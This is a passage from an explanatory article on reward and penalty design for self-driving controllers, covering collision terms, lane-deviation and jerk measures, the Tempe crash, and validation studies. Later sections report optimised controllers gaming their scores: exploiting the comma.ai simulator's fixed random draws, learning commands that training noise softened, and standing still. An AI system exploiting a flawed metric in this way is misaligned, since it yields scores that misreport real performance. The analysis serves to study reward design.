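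One of the others is the 2019 reward of Chen and colleagues, which subtracts 10 points for a collision. At 5 metres per second, the car gains 5 points every tenth of a second, so it gains 10 points in a fifth of a second. On an assumed route of 125 metres, crashing halfway scores 601.5 and staying parked until time runs out scores −50. The collision penalty would have to be above about 660 for crashing to score lower than staying parked.

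The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is more extreme. It gives one point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The penalty for being entirely in the wrong lane is 2 points, which is 100,000 times larger.

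For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues used a stricter test, which asks how much crash risk the reward accepts before staying parked scores better. They took three drives: a crash halfway, a parked car and a successful trip. If G is the total reward for a drive, the indifference point is the success probability p at which setting out and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

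There are then p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash and multiplying by the route length gives the distance driven per crash.

The strictest reward came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. The reward deducts a little for time and for each acceleration, and 1000(v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v. On a 40-metre route, a successful trip scores −31, staying parked for the full 120 seconds scores −120, and crashing at the average speed of 1.35 metres per second scores about −2,342. (The paper's appendix gives −516 for the crash, which leaves out the v² term, but its final result matches −2,342.) The indifference point is 0.962, or 25 successful trips per crash, so a controller that crashed once every 1.02 kilometres would score the same as a parked car, and one that crashed slightly less often would score higher. For the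 other reward that passed, the matching distance was one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers aged 16 and 17 have police-recorded crashes, then multiplied that rate by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a controller that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would be acceptable.

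The factor of 2,000 is rough. The police never hear about many minor collisions, whereas a simulator counts them all. The result also depends on how heavily the reward penalises waiting. If LeTS-Drive's time limit were 60 seconds instead of 120, the parked car would score −60 and the indifference point would move to about 3.2 kilometres per crash. Neither correction is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

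The same arithmetic gives a target for C. Their figures work out to roughly one recorded crash every 75,000 kilometres for a sober teenager. If progress earns one point per metre and we ignore the smaller terms, C must be about 75 million for only driving at least that safe to earn a positive score.

With a crash term C this large, a beginner controller may learn never to move, because it crashes constantly when it does. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training from a controller that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash term and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. They argue that the final reward should reflect how bad a crash is, regardless of how well the controller currently drives. That argument is convincing for scoring, but they leave showing that the training methods work to future research.

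### Rewards published since

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists collision penalties among the most frequently used reward terms in CARLA research. But designers still set the size of these penalties by hand, and Abouelazm and colleagues found that no existing safety standard, including ISO 26262, defines safety in a way a reward function could use.

Some recent rewards still fail the parked-car test. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of forward progress and deducts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, a car that crashes after more than 3.3 metres outscores one that stays parked. Surmann and colleagues deduct a base penalty of 5 for a collision and another 5 for ending the run, but they also deduct 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applies at every time step,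 a car loses more points by waiting a few steps than by crashing.

The scale of the route reward can decide which drive scores higher, as scale does for λ. *CaRL* (2025) rewards the percentage of the route completed, deducts 1 for a collision and ends the run. If a full route counts as 100, crashing halfway earns about 49 points, more than the 0 earned by staying parked. If a full route counts as 1, the same crash earns −0.5, which is less than staying parked.

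*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes a more thorough check. It describes the reward as a small machine that moves between states such as "unsafe" and "collision", and uses verification software to check that no other reward can make up for a safety penalty. This covers every sequence of events in the model, including those that nobody thought to put in a list of pairs.

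### When neither car crashes

A crash term changes nothing if neither drive crashes. The penalties for a sideways move grow with the square of its size, so drive B's figures can be rescaled for smaller moves with the same timing.

Suppose a parked car sticks out into the lane. Staying on the lane centre leaves a gap of 10 centimetres, and moving over by half a metre leaves 60. Moving over adds 1.1 + 1.5λ to the penalty, a sixteenth of the total for drive B, while squeezing past adds nothing. Moving over by one metre to give a cyclist room adds 4.4 + 5.9λ, a quarter of drive B's total. If the car crosses the lane marking, a penalty for leaving the lane is added too. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, a paper written largely by staff at the robotaxi company Waymo, note that California requires automated cars to obey traffic law except where safety calls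 for something else. A fixed penalty for crossing a line applies even when crossing is safer.

In both cases, as with the crash, the worse drive has less deviation and less wobble, so no λ corrects the ranking. The penalty needs a term for the gap to other road users, preferably one that also depends on speed.

Bends are a harder case because the deviation term can penalise a gentler line. Suppose a road turns through 30 degrees with a radius of 100 metres. A driver who starts 0.34 metres outside the lane centre and passes 0.34 metres inside it at the middle of the bend can follow a curve with a radius of about 120 metres. At the same speed, the tyres then supply a sixth less sideways force. Knox and colleagues quote a paper by Jaritz and colleagues on the racing game, in which the reward deducted speed times distance from the centre. The cars took poor lines through bends, partly because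 "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

λ can change how the penalty ranks this pair. If the sideways force builds up over the same time on both curves, the wider one has about 30% less squared jerk, so a large enough λ favours it. Careful people might also disagree about which drive is better, since moving towards the inside of a blind bend can bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. The pair is a fair test only if the driver can see that the road is clear.

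### Hard braking and the Tempe crash

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. One controller brakes gently, building up to 3 metres per second squared over one second, and hits the pedestrian at almost 15 metres per second. Another builds up to 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds and stops after 32 metres. If W covers only steering or lateral jerk, both drives score zero. If W also includes jerk from braking, the build-up of braking adds 9 m²/s⁵ in the gentle drive and 140 m²/s⁵ in the hard stop, so the drive that hits the pedestrian scores better unless C is above 131λ.

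Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn about this effect in insurance. If premiums depend on how often a driver brakes hard, drivers have a reason not to brake hard, even though hard braking is a common way to avoid collisions.

In March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's design included limits on abrupt braking. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation of the crash.

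Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed braking for one second so it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The designers had not programmed it to brake as hard as the limits allowed just to make an impact less severe.

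The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second, and the car hit her at 63 kilometres per hour.

Under the jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which was longer than the time that remained. It had about 22 metres left. By a simple calculation that ignores brake lag, braking at once within this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 kilometres per hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 37.

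Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off when its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

The crash is only indirect evidence about composite penalties. Uber's limits were fixed thresholds in the braking software, with no coefficient. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. But it also concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

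Uber had limited emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for nothing. This is dangerous with traffic behind, so the test drives should include a needless emergency stop and penalise it. J cannot distinguish a needless stop from a necessary one, because it contains nothing about the hazard. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour.

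The list could also include a pair based on the Tempe crash, with one impact at 63 kilometres per hour and one at 37. A fixed crash term scores them equally, but a term that rises with impact speed, like the one in LeTS-Drive, correctly penalises the faster impact more.

### Scoring a whole list of pairs

With dozens of pairs, an engineer may want to know how close a penalty comes to passing as well as whether it fails. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a paper that Knox co-wrote, turn the comparison into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. If neither the person nor the reward ranks any pair as a tie, the score is

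$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. It runs from −1 to 1, and the full version also adjusts for ties.

Their driving example gives a safe trip 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. This reward passes the parked-car test. But a controller that completes 90% of trips safely and crashes on the rest averages 4 points, so it also scores higher than the parked car. A controller with five safe trips per crash averages 0, the same as the parked car.

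Suppose a person ranks the risky controller below the parked car but otherwise ranks the options as the reward does. Four options make six pairs, five of them in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That is fairly high, even though the reward ranks a controller that crashes on every tenth trip above a parked car. The coefficient counts every reversal equally, however dangerous it is, so an engineer should keep a separate list of pairs that the penalty must rank correctly.

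In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners picked a working reward 41% more often when they saw the coefficient, but they only had to choose between finished rewards for a simple game. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Controllers trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. The groups had only six and five people, and even those who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

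The 2026 paper also used ranked pairs to calculate weights automatically for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The team used 118 pairs of drives to learn one set of weights for an aggressive style and one for a timid style. The game's usual reward has a collision weight of 0.5. The timid set raised this to 2.4, and the cars collided less often, overtook less and finished further back. The aggressive set reduced it almost to zero because the people ranking the drives had ranked those with more collisions higher.

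## Checking the measures against human judgement and driving outcomes

A penalty is wrong if it misranks two drives whose order is obvious, but a penalty that ranks such pairs correctly may still rank ordinary drives badly. Researchers test for this by calculating deviation and steering measures for many drives and comparing them with something closer to safety, such as people's ratings, crash records or reaction times.

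### Ratings from people watching clips

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, collected 126 measures of driving quality from 281 papers on human drivers and tested 26 of them on an automated car. They left out measures that need a preset threshold, including the steering reversal rate, and did not test lateral jerk. Two of the more informative wobble measures were therefore not compared with the raters' judgements.

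The car drove in a simulator from the online school Udacity, on three tracks without traffic, at 16 to 48 kilometres per hour. DAVE-2, a neural network that Nvidia published in 2016, steered it from camera images. The team also ran deliberately damaged copies of the network to get bad driving as well as good. They cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds. In total, 63 people rated the driving on a five-point scale, with about five people rating each clip. The raters agreed only moderately. After dropping the questionnaires with the least agreement, the team had average ratings for 96 clips.

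The table shows the correlation between each measure and the ratings. A value of −1 means the ratings fall in a perfect straight line as the measure rises, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.

| Measure | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Maximum distance from lane centre | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.47 |
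| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
| Standard deviation of steering angle | −0.67 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Mean steering speed | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.31 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation of steering speed | −0.32 | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.12 |

Of all 26 measures, mean distance from the lane centre correlated most strongly with the ratings. In a straight-line fit, it accounts for 41% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), while the standard deviation of steering angle accounts for 5%.

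Wobble agrees better with the human ratings when each track is considered separately. A higher standard deviation of steering speed went with lower ratings on all three tracks, although the lake result fell just short of statistical significance. When the tracks are pooled, the correlation shrinks to −0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. This is probably because a twisty track demands more steering however well the car drives, so pooling hides the wobble caused by bad driving. Comparisons of controllers by W should therefore use the same roads.

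Mean steering speed is harder to interpret, since faster steering went with higher ratings on the lake track and lower ratings on the mountain track. If the mean counts left and right movements with opposite signs, a zigzag almost cancels out, so the mean says little about wobble. The standard deviation of lane position correlates negatively with the ratings on every track, but the correlation over all tracks together is 0.38. Differences between tracks can cause such a reversal, but so can a missing minus sign, so the overall figure is poor evidence that people rate weaving more highly.

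These ratings support using D to grade lane keeping on an empty road. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because people rated the quality of the driving, and the network only had to follow the centre of the road.

Jahangirova and colleagues also used the measures to detect faults. They set limits on two to seven measures at a time and flagged a network if it exceeded any limit. This caught between 73% and 100% of the damaged networks, with a false alarm rate of 0 to 7%. An engineer can likewise use D and W to notice when a new version of a controller drives worse than the last, even without knowing how dangerous either version is.

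### Feeling safe in virtual reality

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked fifty people to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The participants watched drives in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG.tech, both on a screen and through a virtual reality headset. The team compared the ratings with a common pass-or-fail test, which a drive fails if the car leaves its lane.

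Participants rated the drives that stayed in their lane as safer, and several said they gave a low rating because the car had left the road. Some also mentioned roughness, including one who complained of slow driving, "unsmooth behavior" and abrupt stops in front of obstacles. These comments show that people notice both kinds of fault, but not how they would weigh one against the other, so they can't determine λ.

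Obstacles on the road made ratings much lower when the car left its lane, but made no significant difference when it stayed in. One participant excused a departure because there was "no object it bumped into". The pass-or-fail test doesn't account for whether there is something to hit, and neither does D, which adds as much for a metre of deviation towards an empty verge as for a metre towards a parked car. The drive with obstacles always came after the one without, so the order may account for part of the difference in ratings.

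Participants also felt safer when they could control the car's speed, even though the program still steered. That drive came late in the session too, so they may have just got used to the simulator. If the effect is real, a safety rating partly measures the rater's sense of control, and two people could rate the same motion differently if only one of them controlled the speed.

Birchler and colleagues give two examples of drives that pass the lane test but that few people would call safe. In one, the car runs a red light. In the other, it ignores a speed bump and approaches solid roadside posts at 50 kilometres per hour.

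### Lane detection scores and simulated driving

In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions determine what it faces next, so engineers can measure the consequences of its mistakes without relying on human judgement. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, used such a test to check the accuracy of software that finds lane markings in camera images, which is an even less direct proxy for safety than D. The standard accuracy score, from a 2017 contest, is the share of points on a detected line that lie within 20 pixels of the true line. It counts errors near the car and far ahead equally, although the near ones matter more for steering.

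Sato and Chen tested four neural networks on 100 one-second clips of real driving. They used openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driving software, to simulate a car that steered by the detected lines. As the simulated car moved, they altered the camera images to match its position and recorded its largest deviation from the lane centre. They then repeated the test with a road patch whose pattern misleads the networks.

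| Network | Accuracy, ordinary road | Largest deviation, ordinary road (m) | Accuracy, misleading patch | Largest deviation, misleading patch (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.48 |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 | 60% | 0.58 |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 | 51% | 0.72 |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 | 59% | 0.38 |

PolyLaneNet was by far the least accurate on the ordinary road, but it kept the car about as close to the lane centre as the others did. With the misleading patch, it ranked third in accuracy but had the smallest deviation.

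The paper's best-known result is a negative correlation between accuracy and deviation across the ordinary clips, ranging from −0.57 to −0.65 depending on the network. Deviation is measured in metres, and less is better. Taken at face value, the correlations therefore mean that the car stayed closer to the centre when detection was more accurate, as we would expect if accuracy were a good proxy. Sato and Chen instead conclude from them that improving the standard scores may have made driving worse. The mismatch in the table supports their argument better than these correlations do.

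A proposed replacement score measures how far the car strays when one camera image affects the steering and the car then follows the true lane centre. On the ordinary road, this score's correlation with the full simulation ranged from 0.38 to 0.93, slightly weaker than plain accuracy's for three of the four networks. With the misleading patch, the new score's correlation was 0.93 to 0.97, while accuracy was almost useless, at −0.27 to 0.08. Checking only ordinary drives would therefore have missed the weakness of accuracy, the standard score.

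The four networks are now several years old, so their ranking is only of historical interest. The study also uses the largest deviation as its outcome, so it compares one proxy with another and can't show whether deviation itself predicts crashes.

### Crashes on real roads

Crashes are too rare for a small study to compare individual drivers. The US National Academies' *Surrogates for Road Departure Crashes* (2013) describes comparing kinds of road instead. If an event in everyday driving is a good stand-in for crashes, it should be more common on the roads where crashes are more common.

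The driving data came from cars with cameras and radar in southeastern Michigan, and the crash data from police reports of single cars leaving the road. The team counted three kinds of event:

- Lateral deviation: the car was further from the lane centre than in 95% of the driving data.
- Lane departure warning: the car's own warning system went off.
- Time to edge crossing: at its current sideways speed, the car would reach the edge of the paved road, including the shoulder, sooner than in 95% of the driving data.

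The National Academies' *Statistical Analysis* reports the comparison. The team sorted roads by whether they were curved or straight, freeway or non-freeway, and rural or urban, and by shoulder width. Sixteen combinations had enough data. The main test was how much more common crashes and each event were on curved than on straight sections of rural non-freeway roads with medium-width shoulders. The table converts the results from logarithms.

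| Event | Crashes in bends compared with straights | Events in bends compared with straights | Ratio of the two (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral deviation | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.84) |
| Lane departure warning | 2.7 times | 3.0 times | 0.92 (0.60 to 1.39) |
| Time to edge crossing | 2.7 times | 3.1 times | 0.90 (0.67 to 1.20) |

A perfect substitute for crashes would have a ratio of 1. Lateral deviation understated the extra risk in bends by about a third, and the interval for its ratio excludes 1, so the team judged it a poor substitute. The other two measures passed this test, and the team ranked time to edge crossing first because the other road features also affected it much as they affected crashes.

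This evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. A measure passes if its interval includes 1, so an imprecise measure passes more easily, and lane departure warnings have the widest interval of the three. The crash figure also differs between rows, even though the crashes are the same, because the method estimates crashes together with each event. If the first row used 2.7 instead of 3.2, the ratio for lateral deviation would be about 1.26, and an interval of the same relative width would just reach 1. The researchers call the work exploratory.

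The result is also about roads rather than drivers. Close approaches to the edge are concentrated where crashes happen, but that doesn't show that a driver who deviates less will crash less often, let alone that a controller will.

The team also estimated how often cars would leave the road on one segment by extrapolating from the shortest times to edge crossing. According to the National Academies' *Executive Summary*, the estimate was 12 departures a year, while police records showed 1.8 crashes a year. The two numbers are compatible because many drivers who leave the road recover without a crash, but a single site is a weak test.

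### Why the time to crossing is more informative

Time to edge crossing is the distance from the side of the car to the edge of the road, divided by the car's speed towards that edge. If a two-metre-wide car is 0.4 metres to the right of the centre of a 3.75-metre lane with a one-metre paved shoulder, its right side is 1.475 metres from the edge of the road. At this same lateral deviation of 0.4 metres, the car would reach the edge in about 15 seconds if it were drifting right at 0.1 metres per second, but in about 2.1 seconds at 0.7 metres per second.

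A car drifting at 0.9 metres per second from the exact centre of the lane also has 2.1 seconds left, even though its lateral deviation is zero. The National Academies team suggests that time to edge crossing works better because it accounts for more of the relevant variables. In this example, those are the direction and speed of the drift and the distance left to the edge.

Time to crossing also reflects some kinds of wobble without needing a coefficient. When the earlier comparison scored an offset drive and a weaving drive by mean square deviation and jerk, their ranking depended on λ. If time to crossing is measured to the lane marking, the weaving car gets within 2.2 seconds of it on every swing. The offset car has no sideways speed, so its time is infinite and it always ranks as safer. A tremor too small to move the car sideways hardly changes the time to crossing but can add a lot to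 W.

An infinite time can be misleading. A car travelling parallel to the lane edge and one centimetre from it gets the same infinite time as one in the middle of the lane, even though a gust of wind could push it over the edge. A designer who uses the measure should therefore also set a minimum distance. The time also jumps from a few seconds to infinity when the drift changes direction. Taking the reciprocal replaces infinity with zero, but the National Academies team found that the reciprocal still fluctuated a great deal on recorded drives.

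As a smoother alternative, the team proposed the yaw rate error, which measures how much the car must change its rate of turn to stay within the lane. For a point on the right-hand lane boundary at distance d, at an angle φ to the right of the car's direction of travel, the fastest the car can turn right without crossing the boundary there is

$$r = \frac{2v\sin\varphi}{d}$$

where v is the car's speed. At 20 metres per second, with a point 30 metres ahead and three degrees to the right, r is 0.07 radians per second, or four degrees per second. If the car is turning right at six degrees per second, the error is two. The method repeats the calculation for points along the boundary and keeps the largest error.

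On a recorded drive with a single lane excursion, the error became positive about one second before the car crossed the boundary. On another drive, the driver kept to the lane well throughout and seemed to make a small steering correction whenever the error approached zero. If attentive drivers steer like this, a penalty on every steering change counts against them. The team picked only three drives to illustrate the measure and didn't compare it with crashes.

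### Abrupt driving and crashes

None of the three events in the Michigan study measures abrupt steering. Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024), in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment*, cite studies of human drivers in which counts of abrupt acceleration and braking helped predict who would have crashes or damage their vehicles. They add that the counts depend heavily on the road and the traffic, because city streets require more hard braking than country roads.

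They propose comparing the driver's speed with the speed that openpilot would have chosen. One of the team drove three scenes in CARLA. In two, a pair of stationary buses blocked the road in plain view, and the driver braked in good time in one and at the last moment in the other. In the third, a bus came out from behind a wall and forced an emergency stop. Counting hard braking does not distinguish the last-moment stop from the emergency stop. Openpilot would have slowed down well before the driver did in the last-moment stop, but at about the same time as the driver in the emergency stop.

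Three drives by one person only demonstrate the idea. The same comparison might distinguish a necessary swerve from an unnecessary one. Driessen and colleagues mention steering as a topic for later research.

### Distracted drivers who keep their lane

Some distractions make people worse drivers while improving their lane keeping. In *Dissecting Driver Behaviors Under Cognitive, Emotional, Sensorimotor, and Mixed Stressors*, Pavlidis, Dcosta and colleagues (2016) had 59 people drive the same simulated highway under four conditions, in random order: without distraction, while answering mathematical and analytical questions, while answering emotionally upsetting questions, and while texting.

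All three distractions increased the average size of the steering angle on a road that was almost entirely straight. Texting also increased the largest lane departures on both sides. With the spoken questions, these departures were smaller in both periods of emotional questions and in one of the two periods of mathematical and analytical questions. Pavlidis and colleagues caution that practice may have had some influence despite the random order.

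With the spoken questions, lane deviation fell while steering activity rose, so whether the distracted drive gets the lower penalty depends on the weight λ. The two terms can't show which ranking is right, because the danger lies mainly in how the driver would respond to something unexpected, which neither term measures.

*Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* reports an average emergency braking reaction time of 0.94 seconds for undistracted drivers and 1.07 seconds for mentally distracted ones. At 20 metres per second, the difference adds about 2.5 metres to the stopping distance. The drives in the study by Pavlidis and colleagues can't show whether distraction leads to more crashes, because in the final test the car accelerated by itself towards another vehicle and almost everyone crashed, distracted or not.

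*What is the difference between perceived and actual risk of distracted driving*, a field study on a highway, found the same contrast between kinds of distraction. Lane deviation was lower during conversation than in normal driving. It rose when drivers had to judge the speed and distance of a vehicle behind them, and this increase was about five times as large as the decrease during conversation.

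*Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) reports steadier steering and slower reactions in the same people. In the experiment, 24 people drove a simulator at up to 80 kilometres per hour and had to brake when a particular sign appeared. In some blocks, other signs often appeared as distractors. The team compared reactions only when the target sign appeared alone, so that any difference came from expecting distractors.

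Drivers took 1.02 seconds to come off the accelerator when they expected no distractors, 1.07 when they expected ones that were easy to tell from the target, and 1.13 when they expected ones that closely resembled it. At 80 kilometres per hour, a car travels 2.4 metres further in 1.13 seconds than in 1.02. Expecting distractors also made steering slightly steadier on curvier stretches, with steering errors rising about 5% less steeply as the road's curvature became more variable. Massironi and colleagues measured the angle of the front wheels against the angle needed to follow the lane centre, not the car's position, so their steering result bears more on wobble than on D.

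One explanation is that lane keeping is automatic for an experienced driver. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* describes a hypothesis by Engström and colleagues that mental load harms only the parts of driving that need deliberate control, such as adapting to signs or to events further down the road, and not normal lane keeping. When another team added gusts of wind to make the task harder, mental load did worsen lane keeping. A test without wind may therefore fail to show the effect of distraction on D, just as it fails to show that a controller is too sluggish.

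The pattern has exceptions. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* cites studies in which mental load improved lane keeping, but also some in which it reduced steering corrections. It notes that the effect varies with the person and the task.

When drivers take their eyes off the road, lane deviation and steering are much better warning signs. *Gaze and Eye Tracking*, a review, reports that visually distracted drivers vary more in lane position and steer less smoothly, although one study found no significant difference in lane keeping. Drunk drivers also weave more, react more slowly and crash more often, so for them higher D and W are associated with greater danger.

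A controller that follows the lane well but is slow to recognise a pedestrian is more like a driver deep in conversation than a drunk one. It will score well on deviation and wobble, so an engineer will find the fault only by putting something unexpected in the road and timing the response.

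## What controllers do when optimised against the penalty

A penalty can rank recorded drives sensibly and still produce bad driving when engineers train a controller on it. The recordings contain only driving that somebody has already tried, but training explores a much wider range of behaviour and keeps whatever lowers the total penalty, including behaviour that nobody thought to test.

### The comma.ai controls challenge

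comma.ai runs a public contest in which entrants write a controller for a simulated car and try to get the lowest score. A drive lasts one minute, in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the controller receives the car's speed, its forward and sideways acceleration, the sideways slope of the road, and the sideways acceleration the car should have now and over the next five seconds. It returns a steering command. *comma Controls Challenge v2*, the contest's instructions, defines the score as

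$$\text{score} = 50\cdot\frac{100}{N}\sum_t\left(a_t-a^*_t\right)^2 + \frac{100}{N-1}\sum_t\left(\frac{a_t-a_{t-1}}{\Delta t}\right)^2$$

where a is the car's sideways acceleration, a* is the target, N is the number of steps and Δt is the length of a step. The first term is the tracking cost with its weight of 50, and the second is the jerk cost. Dividing by 5,000 puts the score in the form D + λW, with λ at 0.02 seconds squared.

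This λ calls for quick reactions. Suppose the target jumps without warning and the car's acceleration does exactly what the controller asks. The method used earlier for the simple car, adapted to separate time steps, shows that the best controller closes a fixed fraction f of the remaining gap at each step:

$$f = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4r}}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\Delta t^2}$$

Here r is 2 and f is one half, so the gap halves every tenth of a second.

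The contest measures sideways acceleration instead of lane position, so a lower penalty can accompany a larger drift from the lane. A steady error of 0.05 metres per second squared adds 12.5 points and, if nothing corrects it, carries the car 2.5 metres sideways in ten seconds. An error with the same mean square that swings from left to right and back every two seconds moves the car less than a centimetre to either side, but adds about 15 points because it also causes jerk. In a real car, the planning software would detect the drift and change the target, but the contest fixes the target in advance. comma.ai does not offer the score as a measure of safety. The contest is useful here because its penalty has exactly two terms and people have worked hard to lower it.

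The baseline is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which steers according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It ignores the upcoming targets and scores about 85. comma.ai lowered the score to 48.0 by tuning six settings of a custom controller with an evolutionary search, which tries many variants, keeps the best and varies them again. Utkarsh Gill's neural network averaged 42.2 over 5,000 drives, as described in *RL is dumb but works* (2026), a post on the blog *the last question*.

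### Errors in the training reward

Gill first trained the network to imitate the PID controller, which gave a score of about 75, and then tried to improve it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For months, PPO made the driving worse, raising the score to 100, 150 and even 300.

The training reward should have been the contest score with its sign reversed, but the code had two mistakes. It left out the factor of 50 on tracking, and it squared the change in acceleration without first dividing by the time step, which made the jerk cost 100 times too small. The formula for f shows what each mistake would do to the best controller for a perfectly obedient car:

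| Training reward | r | Share of the gap closed per step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 50% |
| Factor of 50 missing | 100 | 10% |
| Jerk cost 100 times too small | 0.02 | 98% |
| Both mistakes | 1 | 62% |

Either mistake alone would make the controller very sluggish or very abrupt. Together they largely cancel, leaving λ at half its proper value. Gill's account suggests that the code contained both. If so, the balance between tracking and jerk was nearly right by luck, and the more serious problem may have been that the whole reward was 50 to 100 times too small for the other training settings. Gill also found faults in how the network generated random trial commands, so it is unclear from the account how much of the failure came from the weights.

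One of those faults made training look better than it was. PPO varies the commands at random during training, and the network learned to output extreme commands that this variation softened. When Gill switched the variation off for testing, the steering was too aggressive.

A third mistake in the reward took longer to find. The code scored each steering command against the car's state before the command had taken effect. After correcting this, Gill could remove a planning step that had simulated 16 candidate commands five steps ahead, and the simpler program scored 43.7. Gill's last change lowered the score to 42.2 by running each route ten times and comparing each attempt only with the others on the same route, so that PPO no longer reinforced steering commands just because the road was easy.

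An engineer can catch the two scaling mistakes by comparing the training reward with the official score on the same saved drives. That check would probably miss the timing mistake, because shifting the reward by one step hardly changes the total. To catch it, the engineer has to change a single command and see whether the reward changes at the step where the car responds.

### When a lower score came from the noise

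The contest's simulator is a neural network that, at each step, calculates a probability for each of 1,024 possible values of sideways acceleration and uses those probabilities to draw one at random. When Gill made it return the most likely value every time, the same controller's score fell from 42 to between 10 and 11. About 30 of the 42 points therefore came from the random draws.

A little noise is enough to do this. If every step adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the tracking part of the score rises by 5,000σ² and the jerk part by 20,000σ². A σ of about 0.035 metres per second squared would account for all 30 points, and four-fifths of them would be for wobble that the controller did not cause. This estimate is rough because each value the simulator draws also affects its next prediction.

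Noise on this scale makes differences between controllers look smaller. Gill's score of 42.2 is 12% lower than comma.ai's 48.0, but if both include 30 points of noise, the remaining 12 is a third lower than the remaining 18. The choice of drives also affects the score. Gill's controller scored 40.7 on a set of 100 drives, 1.5 points better than on the full 5,000, a difference as large as the gain from the last improvement in training.

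The noise on each drive is always the same, because the simulator seeds its random number generator from the drive's file name. Gill wrote a search, gave it every random draw in advance, and had it pick the steering commands that scored best with those draws. The search scored 18.3 on the 5,000 drives, an improvement four times as large as the one from comma.ai's controller to Gill's. Gill did not enter it, reasoning that a search that solves for one drive's known draws isn't really a controller. A network trained to imitate the search's commands failed, because the right command depended on the next draw, which was not available to the network.

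According to Gill, the other known solutions that score below 40 are searches of the same kind. Lower scores went with better steering down to about 42, but below 40 they came from knowing the noise, and this change cannot be seen from the score alone. Gill leaves open whether a network with a memory could legitimately predict part of the noise from its past values. Such a network would drive a real car better only if the car's disturbances followed the same pattern.

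### Cars that stand still

A car parked on the lane centre has the lowest possible J, and training on penalties alone produces cars that barely move. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained controllers in CARLA on many rewards, two of which consisted only of a collision penalty. The table shows those two and three others.

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Route completion | Average speed at collision (km/h) |
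|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, first learning algorithm | 0.37 | 1% | 0.24 |
| Collision penalty only, second learning algorithm | 0.43 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Match between the scene and a text description | 0.20 | 2% | 0.003 |
| Weighted sum from Chen, Li and Tomizuka | 21.4 | 29% | 2.07 |
| DriveMind | 19.4 | 98% | 0.01 |

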